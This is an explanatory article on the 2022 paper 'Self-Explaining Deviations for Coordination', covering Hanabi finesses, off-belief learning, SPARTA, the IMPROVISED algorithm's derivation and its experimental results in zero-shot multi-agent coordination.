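# "Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination" (Hu et al., NeurIPS 2022)

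## The problem, the card game and the earlier methods

A self-explaining deviation is a pair of moves by two teammates. One departs from how the team normally acts, in a way that looks like a mistake. The other works out how to respond from that departure alone, and the team does better than it would have by acting as usual. *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (Hu, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) named and formally defined the idea, and introduced IMPROVISED, a planning algorithm that finds such moves and responds to them. The paper belongs to multi-agent learning, the branch of AI that deals with several programs, or programs and people, acting in a shared environment. Skilled human players often make such moves, but the field's standard algorithms mostly do not.

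### An emergency call

The paper's real-world example is a 911 call to the police of Oregon, Ohio, a suburb of Toledo, on 13 November 2019. A woman asked for a pizza. The dispatcher, Tim Teneyck, asked whether she had really called 911 for that, and she said yes and began giving an apartment number. He told her she had the wrong number. When she replied that he was not understanding her, he realised she needed help. He asked whether the other guy was still there, and she said yes, she needed a large pizza. He asked whether she needed medical help, and she said no, with pepperoni. Teneyck sent officers and told them to turn their sirens off before they arrived. They arrested the boyfriend of the caller's mother on a domestic violence charge, according to CNN's *Woman calls 911 to report domestic violence allegation* (2019).

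Hu, Sokota and colleagues identify two features of the call. First, the dispatcher could tell that something was off, because ordering food from the police looks like a mistake under common practice. Second, the caller and dispatcher could each work out the right response separately, from what both knew about the world and from the odd request itself. The July 2022 preprint, an earlier version of the paper, also notes that the order helps the caller only if the dispatcher departs from routine too, because a dispatcher who sticks to routine ends the call. This point is important for the algorithm.

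Press reports suggest that the two of them may have relied partly on prior convention, which makes the example less clean than it looks in the transcript. The trick was already circulating before the call. PolitiFact, checking a Facebook post that recommended it, found a 2014 Reddit story by a self-described 911 operator and a 2015 Super Bowl advertisement built on the same idea. Teneyck's police chief told NBC News, in a story that TODAY carried, that neither of them had ever heard of the method. But *Daughter's 'pizza order' was really 911 call for help* (Koop, 2019) reports that Teneyck told a Toledo television station, "You see it on Facebook," and added that nobody gets training for it. His own words deserve more weight than his chief's summary, and they suggest that he had at least come across the idea.

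He also had good reason to take the order at face value. According to Knowles (2019), in *Woman orders pizza from 911 to rescue mother from domestic abuse*, Teneyck had fielded real attempts to order pizza from 911 and reckoned that about half his calls were mistakes, so the request alone was consistent with an ordinary misdial. But the caller went on ordering after he had corrected her, and he told CNN that her insistence tipped him off. The chief credited her tone of voice as well, in KGO-TV's *Woman calls 911, 'orders pizza' to signal domestic violence* (2019). The example therefore supports the first feature better than the second. The deviation did stand out, after some back and forth, but Teneyck had probably seen the trick described, and he thought a dispatcher in a larger jurisdiction might well have lost the call.

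### Hanabi and the finesse

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who can see everyone's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster et al., 2019) proposed it as a benchmark for AI because good play depends on reasoning about what teammates believe and intend. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card on a pile, so the maximum score is 25.

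On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points to every matching card in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and each discard restores one. If a player plays a card that does not come next in its colour, the team loses one of its three lives. Losing the third life ends the game and reduces the score to zero. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need. Players therefore also infer what a teammate intends by a hint. If a teammate uses a token to point at one card, that card is probably worth playing now.

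The finesse exploits that habit. *The Finesse*, a page in an online guide to Hanabi conventions, has a three-player example. The red pile stands at 2. Alice moves first, then Bob, then Cathy. Bob's newest card is the red 3 and Cathy holds the red 4, but neither knows their own card.

Alice can see both cards. She spends a token to tell Cathy which of her cards is red. Cathy knows that the red 3 comes next and takes the hint to mean that she has it. She can see a red 3 in Bob's hand, but the deck contains two. If nothing changes before her turn, she will play her card, which is really the red 4, and the play will fail.

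Bob moves before Cathy and can see that her card is the red 4. The usual reading of Alice's hint would lead Cathy to misplay it and lose a life. Bob assumes that Alice knows what she is doing, so he looks for a reason her hint would be good. It would be good if the red 3 were played before Cathy's turn, and only Bob can do that. He concludes that he is holding the red 3, although no one has told him anything about his hand. He plays his newest card without knowing what it is, and it is the red 3. Cathy then plays her red 4 safely, and the team has gained two points for the one token Alice spent.

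Bob can infer that he has the red 3, but not which of his five cards it is. Under the guide's rule, he plays the leftmost card that no hint has touched, unless a card that already has a hint could be the one Alice means. Bard and colleagues describe a similar play in a four-player game and think players could find it without established conventions, but this too requires the card to be "in a predictable position", such as the newest. Expert players thus have a convention for the last step of the inference, much as Teneyck had Facebook.

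### Blueprints, beliefs and strangers

Describing this to a machine requires a precise definition of normal play. A policy is a rule for choosing a move given what a player has seen so far. The blueprint is the policy that every player normally follows and knows the others follow. It can come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, or from behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to imitate recorded human moves. The paper's main Hanabi runs use a behaviour-cloned blueprint.

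The public belief is the probability distribution over the players' private information that anyone could compute from common knowledge. In Hanabi, the calculation begins with every possible deal. Each hint rules out the hands that contradict it, and each move rules out the hands for which the blueprint prescribes a different move. The second kind of elimination lets a hint convey more than its literal content. If the blueprint prescribes naming a card's colour only when the card is playable, the hint "green" also rules out every unplayable green card.

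This is also the step where ordinary inference fails on a finesse. Alice and Bob can both see Cathy's red 4, and a blueprint without finesses would never have Alice give her hint in that situation, whatever Bob is holding. When Bob rules out the hands that don't fit the hint, none remain, so he needs another way to interpret it.

Two teammates who have trained together can agree on anything, including codes that no outsider could guess. Much of the work behind the paper tries to prevent this. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) posed the problem of agents that train independently and must cooperate at their first meeting, with no chance to compare strategies beforehand. In their example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pick the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A program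 that practises with a copy of itself (self-play) will settle on one of the nine and earn the full reward. But a stranger has probably settled on a different one, and the expected reward between strangers is about 0.11. The sensible choice is the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one both can single out.

Zero-shot coordination still allows some prior agreement. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) wrote that earlier work let players share a learning algorithm and only forbade them to share labels for actions and observations. They proved that the 2020 method, other-play, can still end in a tie between incompatible solutions, and that breaking the tie requires the kind of arbitrary choice the setting was meant to exclude.

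### Off-belief learning

In Hanabi, agents that rely on private codes score far lower with partners that don't share them. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) reports that one set of self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with themselves and 2.52 with agents from other training runs of the same method. The paper proposes separating how an agent interprets past actions from how it plans future ones.

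Training begins with a fixed policy, $\pi_0$, and produces a new one, $\pi_1$. At each turn the agent takes everything it has observed and works out what the hidden cards would probably be if all earlier moves had come from $\pi_0$. This holds even though the other players were in fact using $\pi_1$. It then picks the move that promises the highest score on the assumption that everyone, itself included, plays $\pi_1$ from here on. The value that the agent assigns to its situation is

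$$V(o)=\sum_{h} P(h\mid o,\pi_0)\,W(h,\pi_1)$$

where $o$ is what the agent has seen and the sum runs over every full history $h$ of the game, hidden cards included, that fits it. $P(h\mid o,\pi_0)$ is the probability that $h$ would have, given $o$, if everyone had played $\pi_0$, and $W(h,\pi_1)$ is the expected score from that point if everyone plays $\pi_1$.

For the first level, $\pi_0$ chooses uniformly at random. The probability that a random player makes a given move doesn't depend on the cards it can see, so this probability cancels out in Bayes' rule and the choice of move is no evidence about those cards. The agent therefore learns only the literal content of a hint, such as that a card a teammate has called green is green. It can still learn to give useful hints, because it expects its partners to act sensibly on literal information in future.

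A small game shows the difference. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light at no penalty, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or leave the game with 1 point. Self-play agents use the light as a code for the animal. When paired with agents from other training runs, they win 10 about half the time and lose 10 the rest. Agents with first-level off-belief learning remove the barrier and end up with 5 points with any partner. An agent trained to do well with a random partner leaves with 1 point because it expects Bob to guess at random.

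The procedure can then repeat with the first-level policy as $\pi_0$. A second-level agent assumes that a competent first-level player made the past moves, so when a partner passes up an apparently good move, the agent infers that the partner probably knows a reason not to make it. Hu and colleagues prove that each step has exactly one result for a given starting policy and a fixed amount of randomness in the choice of moves. This is why separate training runs agree with one another. In two-player Hanabi, first-level agents average 20.92 points with themselves and 20.85 with partners from other runs. Fourth-level agents average 24.10 and 23.76.

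Off-belief learning does not teach Bob the finesse. At the first level, Bob treats Alice's red hint as a random act and learns nothing from it about his own hand. At higher levels, he interprets the hint as the level below would have meant it, so he has no reason to infer from it that he holds the red 3 unless that level already plays finesses. The method prevents arbitrary codes by fixing the meaning of moves in advance, but a finesse requires a move to take on a new meaning during the game. *Off-Belief Learning* acknowledges a similar limitation at the end, noting that people introduce conventions within a single game and that capturing this would take "fundamentally new methods".

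### SPARTA and the one-sided search

Search during play can also improve a blueprint. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) presents SPARTA, a search method that starts from a blueprint the players have agreed on and provably never does worse than the blueprint alone, up to a bounded approximation error. SPARTA raised the best known Hanabi score from 24.08 to 24.61.

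*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes the basic version, in which one player searches and assumes that the others will always play the blueprint. The searching player keeps a belief about the hidden cards. For each legal move, it samples possible deals, simulates the game forward from each, and averages the scores. It then picks the move with the highest average.

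If Alice searches alone, she simulates giving the red hint and assumes that Bob will follow the blueprint. Bob makes his usual move, perhaps a discard, and then Cathy plays the red 4 and the team loses a life. The hint repeatedly looks bad in simulation, so Alice never gives it. A search on Bob's side does no better, because without a reason to believe he holds the red 3, playing an unknown card is a poor gamble. Either move is bad on its own, but together they gain two points. The caller in Ohio would have faced the same problem if she had assumed that the dispatcher would treat her call as a misdial. A one-sided search can still find a finesse if the blueprint happens to make Bob play the right card, but it can't plan for him to deviate from the blueprint.

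SPARTA also has a version in which both players search. Each must reconstruct the other's search for every hand and history the other might have, and in Hanabi there can be about 10 million of these, according to *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021). When the number is too large, the method falls back on the one-sided version. Even when both players search, it evaluates only one next action at a time, because searching over every joint change of plan is infeasible. Hu, Sokota and colleagues instead search a restricted set of joint deviations, in which Bob's reply depends only on public information and Alice's move.

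### How the paper came about

The work first appeared as Hu's *Self-Explaining Deviations for Zero-Shot Coordination* at a 2021 workshop on human-AI collaboration at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The July 2022 preprint omitted "Zero-Shot" from its title, and the final version appeared at NeurIPS later that year.

*Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* draws on off-belief learning, but less than the shared authorship suggests. Hu, Wu, Cui and Foerster worked on both papers, although the ICML proceedings version of *Off-Belief Learning* omits Wu from its author list. The Hanabi code for IMPROVISED is in the public repository for off-belief learning. The team examined four candidate blueprints, including a fifth-level off-belief agent, and chose a human-imitating policy that also comes from the earlier project. IMPROVISED itself does not involve off-belief training and can start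 from any blueprint that all the players know.

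## The definition and the algorithm

### The trampoline-tiger game

Hu and colleagues introduce the theory with a two-move game. Alice stands on a balcony, and Bob stands on the ground next to a lever. Pulling the lever puts a trampoline under the balcony with probability 0.1 and otherwise releases a tiger. Alice can see which it will do, and she decides whether to jump. Bob sees only whether she jumps, then decides whether to pull the lever. The pair score 1 if Alice lands on a trampoline and 0 if neither of them does anything. Alice dies if she jumps without a trampoline, and the tiger eats Bob if he releases it. Both outcomes carry large penalties.

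Suppose the blueprint is that Alice never jumps and Bob never pulls. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If Alice starts jumping, Bob doesn't pull the lever and she dies. If Bob starts pulling regardless of what Alice does, he risks the tiger while she is still on the balcony. Pulling only if she jumps gains nothing, because she never jumps. The blueprint is still an equilibrium even if the lever produces a trampoline 99 times out of 100.

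Alice and Bob can do better if both change what they do. Alice has no reason to jump when there is a tiger, so if Bob trusts her judgement, he can take a jump as proof that there is a trampoline, and pull. Alice can foresee this, so she can safely jump when she sees a trampoline. A search that changes only one player's policy, such as SPARTA, misses this plan because neither change helps without the other.

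### Three conditions

Hu and colleagues keep a joint search manageable by assuming that players take turns and everyone sees the moves, and that Bob can find the right reply without using his private information. In Hanabi, Bob can see Alice's cards, but he must ignore them when he interprets her deviation, because Alice has to predict his reply and could not be sure of one that depended on cards only he can see.

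The definition needs some notation. The blueprint is $\pi$, and $b$ is the public belief that Alice and Bob share. In a finesse both of them see Cathy's hand, so $b$ includes her cards. Alice's information state, $s$, is everything she has seen, including what Bob has not. The number $q(s)$ is the future score Alice expects if everyone follows the blueprint. If she plays $a$, Bob replies with $r$ and everyone then returns to the blueprint, she expects $q(s,a,r)$. (Both values also depend on $\pi$ and $b$, which the notation leaves out.)

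A pair of moves $(a,r)$ is a self-explaining deviation if it meets three conditions. One concerns its value:

$$q(s,a,r)\ \ge\ q(s)$$

Alice must expect the pair to do at least as well as it would under the blueprint. The paper's wording is "higher", but the formula allows equality. Only Alice can check this condition, because it depends on what she privately knows, so Bob has to trust that it holds.

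Her move must also stand out:

$$P(a\mid\pi,b)\ \le\ \epsilon$$

Someone following the blueprint would almost never make this move, given what both players know. If players following the blueprint often made it, Bob could not tell a deviation from ordinary play. The designer of the algorithm sets the threshold $\epsilon$ for "almost never".

The remaining condition ties Bob's reply to what both players can see:

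$$r\ \sim\ f(b,a)$$

The response function $f$ takes only the public belief and Alice's move as input. It may return probabilities over several replies. Alice uses it to predict Bob's reply, and Bob uses it to choose his reply.

The definition restricts the inputs to $f$ but not how $f$ uses them. Two players could agree beforehand that any strange hint means "play your fourth card", and that code would meet all three conditions whenever it improved the outcome, even though the hint would not explain itself. An informal description in the paper's July 2022 preprint came closer to the intuition because it required Bob to have a "unique" reply that could lead to a better outcome than usual, but the final version dropped the word "unique". Whether a deviation is self-explaining in the ordinary sense therefore depends on the $f$ that the algorithm supplies.

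### From a joint search to a single pair

IMPROVISED consists of a method for computing $f$ and a rule that tells Alice when to deviate. The derivation starts from the best joint plan:

$$\max_{\Gamma_1,\Gamma_2}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\,\max\big[\,q(s,\Gamma_1(s),\Gamma_2(\Gamma_1(s))),\ q(s)\,\big]$$

Here $\Gamma_1$ gives Alice a move for each thing she might have seen, and $\Gamma_2$ gives Bob a reply to each of her moves. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}$ averages over everything Alice might have seen, weighted by the public belief. The inner maximum is there because Alice can stay with the blueprint whenever deviating would do worse. Bob can tell whether she has deviated, because she deviates only with moves the blueprint does not use.

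The number of plans grows very quickly. If Alice might be in any of five information states and has four moves, she has $4^5=1{,}024$ possible rules. If Bob has three replies to each move, he has $3^4=81$ possible rules, which makes 82,944 combinations.

Hu and colleagues therefore solve an easier problem first, in which the players may use only one pair of moves, whatever Alice has seen. They set $\epsilon$ to zero, so her half of the pair must be a move that the blueprint never makes in any situation consistent with $b$. Bob's half must be legal whatever he privately knows. If no such reply exists, Alice follows the blueprint. Every pair that breaks these rules gets a value of minus infinity, and $\hat q$ stands for the values after that adjustment. The players then look for

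$$(a^*,r^*)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a,r}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\,\max\big[\hat q(s,a,r),\ q(s)\big]$$

They score each of the twelve pairs in each of the five information states, which takes 60 evaluations instead of a search through 82,944 plans. In general, the number of evaluations is $O(|\mathcal S_1||\mathcal A_1||\mathcal A_2|)$, proportional to the product of the number of Alice's information states, the number of her moves and the number of Bob's moves. This count excludes the work of finding the $q$ values, which the players have to estimate by simulation in a game like Hanabi.

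The calculation uses only information that both players have, so each can do it alone and arrive at the same pair, provided there are no ties. Alice then uses her private information to check whether the pair beats the blueprint in her actual situation. If it does, she plays $a^*$, and otherwise she makes her normal move. If Bob sees $a^*$, he replies with $r^*$.

In the trampoline-tiger game, jumping is the only move the blueprint never makes, so there are two pairs to score. If Alice jumps and Bob pulls, the pair get 1 with a trampoline. With a tiger they get a large penalty, but Alice would see the tiger and stay put, so the inner maximum replaces the penalty with 0:

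$$0.1\times\max(1,0)+0.9\times\max(\text{large penalty},0)=0.1$$

If Alice jumps and Bob does not pull, she dies in either case, so she would never jump and the score is 0. The pair "jump, pull" has the highest value, 0.1, which is the probability of a trampoline, compared with 0 for the blueprint.

The same maximum guarantees that the method's average return is at least the blueprint's, because Alice takes the better of the deviation and the blueprint in every information state. Hu and colleagues call this guarantee weak, since the method may not improve on the blueprint. The guarantee depends on accurate values and on Bob replying as Alice expects.

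### Ties and Alice's final choice

Suppose that two situations, A and B, are equally likely and the blueprint is worth 0 in both. Alice knows which one holds and has one possible deviation, $x$. If Bob replies with $y$, they gain 1 point in A and lose 1 in B. If he replies with $z$, they lose 1 in A and gain 1 in B. Each reply scores $0.5\times1+0.5\times0=0.5$, because Alice would follow the blueprint in the situation where that reply loses a point. If she plays $x$ in A, hoping for $y$, Bob can't tell that she wants $y$ rather than $z$.

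Hu and colleagues do not let Bob settle this by an arbitrary rule. They make his reply random, with probabilities that depend on the scores:

$$f(b,a)=\operatorname{softmax}_{r}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\max\big[\hat q(s,a,r),\,q(s)\big]\,/\,t\,\Big]$$

The softmax function gives each reply a weight of $e^{\text{score}/t}$ and divides it by the total weight to get a probability. Bob nearly always plays the best reply when the temperature $t$ is low, and spreads his choices more evenly when it is high. Replies with equal scores always get equal probabilities, so in the example he plays $y$ and $z$ half the time each. Alice then expects $0.5\times1+0.5\times(-1)=0$ in either situation, which is no better than the blueprint, so she stays with it.

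The temperature also matters when there is no tie. In the trampoline-tiger game, pulling scores 0.1 and not pulling scores 0. At $t=1$, Bob would pull only about 52% of the time after a jump, so jumping would be a mistake for Alice. At $t=0.01$, he would pull more than 99.99% of the time.

With $f$ fixed, Alice knows how Bob will answer each deviation, so she no longer has to restrict herself to one. She looks at her own information state, computes the expected score of every deviation and takes the best one if its expected score exceeds $q(s)$. On average, choosing after seeing $s$ never does worse than committing to a single deviation beforehand. Hu and colleagues call this final form of the algorithm IMPROVISED<sup>E</sup>.

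Bob may either draw his reply at random from $f$ or simply play the top-scoring one. The second option is risky because Alice may have deviated in a situation where she was counting on him to sometimes choose the second-best reply, and she can lose if he never does.

Bob's reasoning has a larger gap, which appears when we add a move to the tie example. Suppose Alice can also play $w$, another move the blueprint never makes. Playing $w$ then $z$ has the same result as $x$ then $z$, but $w$ then $y$ always loses a point. At a low temperature, Bob almost always answers $w$ with $z$, so Alice plays $w$ in situation B and gains a point. In situation A she still can't use $x$, because Bob would split his replies to it evenly.

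A shrewder Bob would notice that Alice would have played the unambiguous $w$ if she had wanted $z$, so $x$ must mean $y$. The team could then gain a point in both situations. The full joint search would find this plan, but IMPROVISED misses it because $f$ compares each strange move only with the blueprint, not with the other strange moves Alice could have made. This limitation qualifies the paper's claim that the algorithm performs the optimal deviation "under some assumptions". The preprint by Hu and colleagues gave a more specific condition, describing the softmax solution as optimal if Alice can make only one deviation across all her information states.

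### Expected score or chance of improvement

The paper has a second variant, IMPROVISED<sup>P</sup>, in which Bob ranks his replies by how likely they are to improve on the blueprint, regardless of by how much:

$$r\ \sim\ \operatorname{softmax}_{r}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\,I\big[\hat q(s,a,r)>q(s)\big]\,/\,t\,\Big]$$

The indicator $I$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so its average is a probability.

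Suppose one reply gains 10 points over the blueprint with probability 0.2, another gains 1 point with probability 0.8, and neither gains anything otherwise. Variant E scores them at 2 and 0.8 and ranks the 10-point reply first, while variant P scores them at 0.2 and 0.8 and ranks the 1-point reply first. If Bob reliably plays the top-ranked reply and Alice deviates only when that helps, the team gains 2 points on average with E and 0.8 with P.

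Hu and colleagues suggest that P may nevertheless be closer to how people reason. The derivation offers no evidence for this, but it is plausible for the finesse, where Bob asks what would make Alice's hint sensible and does not compare precise expected scores.

### Is the response function a prior agreement?

The designer chooses $f$, and both players must use it. One could object that this is just a convention, since the players have agreed on the meaning of odd moves before the game begins.

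The objection is partly right. A code needs an entry for every signal, and someone who has not seen the list cannot reconstruct it. IMPROVISED, however, uses one rule for all games: a player assumes that the strange move was meant to help and finds the reply that would make it help most. An outsider could arrive at that reasoning independently. The softmax also stops the players from relying on arbitrary tie-breaks. The players therefore don't need to agree on what any particular move means.

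They do need to agree on how to work it out. Variants E and P are both reasonable, but they lead Bob to different replies in the example above. If Alice runs E and Bob runs P, Alice will deviate when the 10-point gain is available, and Bob will usually choose the other reply. Players with different temperatures can also misjudge each other.

Treutlein and colleagues propose that in zero-shot coordination, players should be free to agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm, but not to share random seeds, parameters or code. By this standard, players could agree on the idea behind IMPROVISED, but not on the exact form of $f$, which is an implementation detail. Both players also need the same blueprint, which they could not share because a trained policy is a large set of parameters. A training method that reliably produced the same policy in separate runs, as off-belief learning aims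 to, would ease the problem with the blueprint but not the one with $f$.

Hu and colleagues concede much of this in the final version. They write that IMPROVISED "requires exact knowledge of all teammates' policies" and assumes that the teammates run it too. They call both assumptions unrealistic in real coordination settings. In the preprint's limitations paragraph, they had discussed only the amount of computation required and the difficulty of learning the values.

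### What Alice must know about Bob

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) studies how much shared knowledge a finesse requires. It uses epistemic logic, the formal study of what agents know about the world and about one another's knowledge. Its simplified version of the finesse leaves out the colours. Bob's leftmost card is a 1 and Cathy holds a 2. Alice could tell Bob about his 1, or tell Cathy about the 2 and rely on Bob to work out that he has a 1.

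In the model, Alice gives Cathy the hint if Bob has a 1, and otherwise tells Bob that he doesn't have a 1. If Bob knows this strategy, he can conclude from the hint to Cathy that he has a 1. Otherwise, he learns nothing about his own card, because as far as he knows, Alice might have given Cathy the same hint whatever he held.

Alice can give the hint safely only if she knows that Bob knows her strategy. If he knows it but she doesn't know that he does, he would draw the right conclusion, but she would be taking a risk by giving the hint. Even when she does know this, Sierra Miranda and Studer also assume a convention that a player who might have several playable cards plays the leftmost.

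This is less than common knowledge, in which Alice knows that Bob knows that Alice knows, and so on without end. Hu and colleagues assume common knowledge of the blueprint, which is more than this single play requires. (Sierra Miranda and Studer do find that common knowledge of strategies is necessary for a different task, in which two agents must agree on a value.)

The analysis also supports the objection about $f$. In the logical model, the finesse is already part of the strategy that Bob knows, so the hint does not deviate from it. The same is true of IMPROVISED if the whole procedure counts as Alice's strategy. Her hint departs from the blueprint, but it is consistent with the rule "follow the blueprint unless the algorithm finds something better", and Bob has to know that she is playing by that rule. However, the logical model has no payoffs by which Bob could judge whether a move is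 rational, so it can't settle whether he could decode the hint by assuming only that Alice is rational.

### Forward induction

Game theorists call that kind of inference forward induction. A player who sees an unexpected move assumes that it had a purpose and revises their beliefs to fit. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) formalized this in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* using the notion of strong belief. A player strongly believes something if they believe it at the start of the game and keep believing it until the evidence rules it out. In the simplest form of forward induction, the player strongly believes that the other player is rational.

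The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives a standard example. One player can take a guaranteed payoff of 2 or enter a second game, where her payoff depends on whether the other player chooses left or right. Entering makes sense only if she thinks the chance of left is at least two-thirds. If he sees her enter and believes she is rational, he can infer what she expects and therefore how she will play, and his best response is to choose left.

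Self-explaining deviations closely resemble forward induction, although Hu and colleagues do not mention forward induction and neither of these game-theory sources discusses self-explaining deviations. In the trampoline-tiger game, forward induction gives the right answer without any $f$. Jumping makes sense if there is a trampoline and Alice expects Bob to pull, but not if there is a tiger. If Bob still believes that Alice is rational after she jumps, he concludes that there is a trampoline. In the tie example, the same reasoning leaves him undecided, since a rational Alice might have been hoping for either reply.

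Players who use forward induction still need agreement in harder cases, because it comes in several versions. Battigalli and Siniscalchi decline to call any version the "right" one, and show that the versions rest on different assumptions about how players revise their beliefs. Two players who both reason from rationality could therefore interpret the same surprising action differently, much as users of E and P would.

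The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that a player surprised by a move must first decide whether it was an isolated mistake or reveals something about what the other player expects. IMPROVISED always interprets the move the second way, because its formula for $f$ assumes that Alice deviates only when doing so helps. Bob will therefore pull the lever even if Alice stumbles off the balcony when the lever is set to release a tiger.

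## The experiments in a toy game and in Hanabi

### Learning algorithms in the trampoline-tiger game

Hu and colleagues first ran IMPROVISED on the trampoline-tiger game, starting from the blueprint in which Alice never jumps and Bob never pulls. Both variants found the best plan in every run and averaged 0.1 points.

For comparison, Hu et al. trained two standard learning algorithms on the same game. MAPPO improves each player's policy by trial and reward, using a shared estimate of how well the team is doing. QMIX learns a value for each player's moves and combines these into a team value. They ran MAPPO from 20 random starting points with mostly default settings, and QMIX with 24 combinations of settings. All 44 runs quickly learned to avoid the large penalties. Within 500,000 steps, or 250,000 plays of the game, only two MAPPO runs and no QMIX runs found the best plan, so MAPPO averaged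 0.01 points and QMIX 0. Two other methods, value-decomposition networks and the simplified action decoder, also failed.

At the start of training, both players act more or less at random. If Bob pulls half the time, only one in twenty random jumps ends well, because a jump needs both a trampoline and a pull. Alice soon stops jumping, so Bob cannot learn what a jump could mean. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026), in which language models solve the game from a description, also attributes the failures to learning the two players' policies independently.

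IMPROVISED has an advantage in this comparison. It starts with a full model of the game and a blueprint, and has only two pairs of moves to score, while the learners start from scratch and have to discover the payoffs by playing. Perfect success for IMPROVISED follows from the derivation, so these runs mostly confirm that the program implements the method correctly.

Learning may still be able to escape such traps, even though these learners failed. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) describes a version of MAPPO that stays optimistic about a move even if it went badly when combined with a partner's poor choice. This version reached the best joint outcome in a task with a similar trap, where ordinary MAPPO failed, but it was not tested on the trampoline-tiger game.

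### Finding places for a finesse

The Hanabi experiments use three players, the fewest that allow the kind of finesse described earlier. Hu and colleagues first had a blueprint play 1,000 games with itself. They then searched these games for situations they called "finesse-able", in which Alice could see that Bob's newest card was playable and that Cathy held a card that would become playable once Bob played his. Neither card could have received a hint.

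A finesse is worthwhile only if Cathy then plays her card. To check this, they forced Alice to give the hint and Bob to play his newest card, and let Cathy follow the blueprint. If she played the right card, they called the situation "finesse-complete". They repeated the procedure with four candidate blueprints:

| Blueprint | Finesse-able situations | Finesse-complete | Share completed |
|---|---|---|---|
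| SAD (simplified action decoder) | 1,375 | 597 | 43.42% |
| Other-play | 1,537 | 512 | 33.31% |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 1,100 | 356 | 32.36% |
| Behaviour clone | 1,376 | 1,183 | 85.97% |

Opportunities for a finesse were common with every blueprint, but only the behaviour clone usually completed it. The clone had probably picked up the human habit of playing a card that a hint singles out. The other three agents learned without human data, and agents trained that way can give hints other meanings. With one of them as Cathy, most finesses would fail at the last step, and Alice would often be right not to try. Hu and colleagues therefore used the behaviour clone in all the later experiments.

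Because of this choice, Cathy's part of the finesse comes from human convention, which the clone has learned, and IMPROVISED has to supply only Alice's and Bob's parts. The clone had learned the habit that a finesse exploits, but it made only one finesse itself in the 1,183 situations where one would have worked. The other three agents made none. Hu and colleagues report no IMPROVISED results with the other blueprints, so it is unclear how well the method would do with a team whose hints don't follow human conventions.

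### Running the search

Searching all pairs of moves would take too much computation, so Hu and colleagues let Alice deviate only by giving Cathy a hint and let Bob reply only by playing a card. A five-card hand can receive at most ten different hints, and Bob has five cards to choose from, so at most 50 pairs remain. The restriction also steers the search towards finesses by ruling out pairs such as a strange discard that Bob answers with a hint.

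Alice first uses the public belief to draw 1,000 hands that Bob might hold. She works out what the blueprint would do with each hand and keeps only the hints that it never gives. For each of Bob's possible hands, she then draws 100 hands that she might hold, and for each of those she simulates the rest of the game with every remaining pair of moves. With all 50 pairs, that makes five million simulated games. She averages the results to get the response function $f$.

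Alice uses what she knows about Bob's real hand only after this. She runs about 10,000 further simulations, divided among the possible hints, and deviates if the best hint is expected to score at least 0.05 points more than the blueprint. On his turn, Bob repeats the calculation of $f$ with his own random numbers. He uses the result to determine whether her hint was a deviation and, if so, which card to play.

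The two players' calculations take about two hours in total for one situation on five CPU cores and one GPU. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* reports that SPARTA, the one-sided search, takes about four seconds per move in two-player Hanabi on the same hardware.

Hu and colleagues needed shortcuts to run full games, so they reduced the 1,000 possible hands to 400 and computed $f$ once for both players. A game still took 10 to 12 hours on 20 CPU cores and two GPUs, so 100 games would take six or seven weeks on one such machine.

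Sharing $f$ matters more than the smaller sample does, because Bob used the same numbers Alice had based her prediction on, so the two no longer had to work out the reply separately. Hu and colleagues justify this shortcut by saying that $f$ hardly changes with the random numbers, but they give no figures. The runs on single situations are better evidence on this point, since the players in those runs computed $f$ separately and shared no random seed.

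### How often it finesses

For the main test, Hu and colleagues randomly picked 1,000 of the clone's 1,183 finesse-complete situations. They also ran 100 full games. In these, each player first checked whether a teammate had just made a move that the blueprint would almost never make. If so, the player took the matching role in the deviation. Otherwise the player looked for a deviation to start. Hu and colleagues also tested SPARTA on the same selected situations, with the same limits on which moves it could change.

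| Method | Finesses in 1,000 situations | Average score in those games | Finesses in 100 full games | Average score in full games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 0 | 17.18 ± 0.28 | not reported | 17.80 ± 0.85 |
| SPARTA | 52 | not reported | 3 | not reported |
| IMPROVISED, variant E | 264 | 18.08 ± 0.28 | 29 | 23.54 ± 0.14 |
| IMPROVISED, variant P | 269 | 18.18 ± 0.27 | 21 | not reported |

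In the selected situations, IMPROVISED finessed about five times as often as SPARTA. This is the paper's clearest result. Both methods had the same blueprint, situations and permitted moves, and the main difference was whether Alice could plan for Bob to deviate as well.

Still, IMPROVISED did not finesse in nearly three-quarters of the situations where it could have. Hu and colleagues suggest that it may have found no deviation worth making, or a better one that was not a finesse. Because the search was restricted, any alternative deviation would still have been a hint to Cathy followed by a play from Bob.

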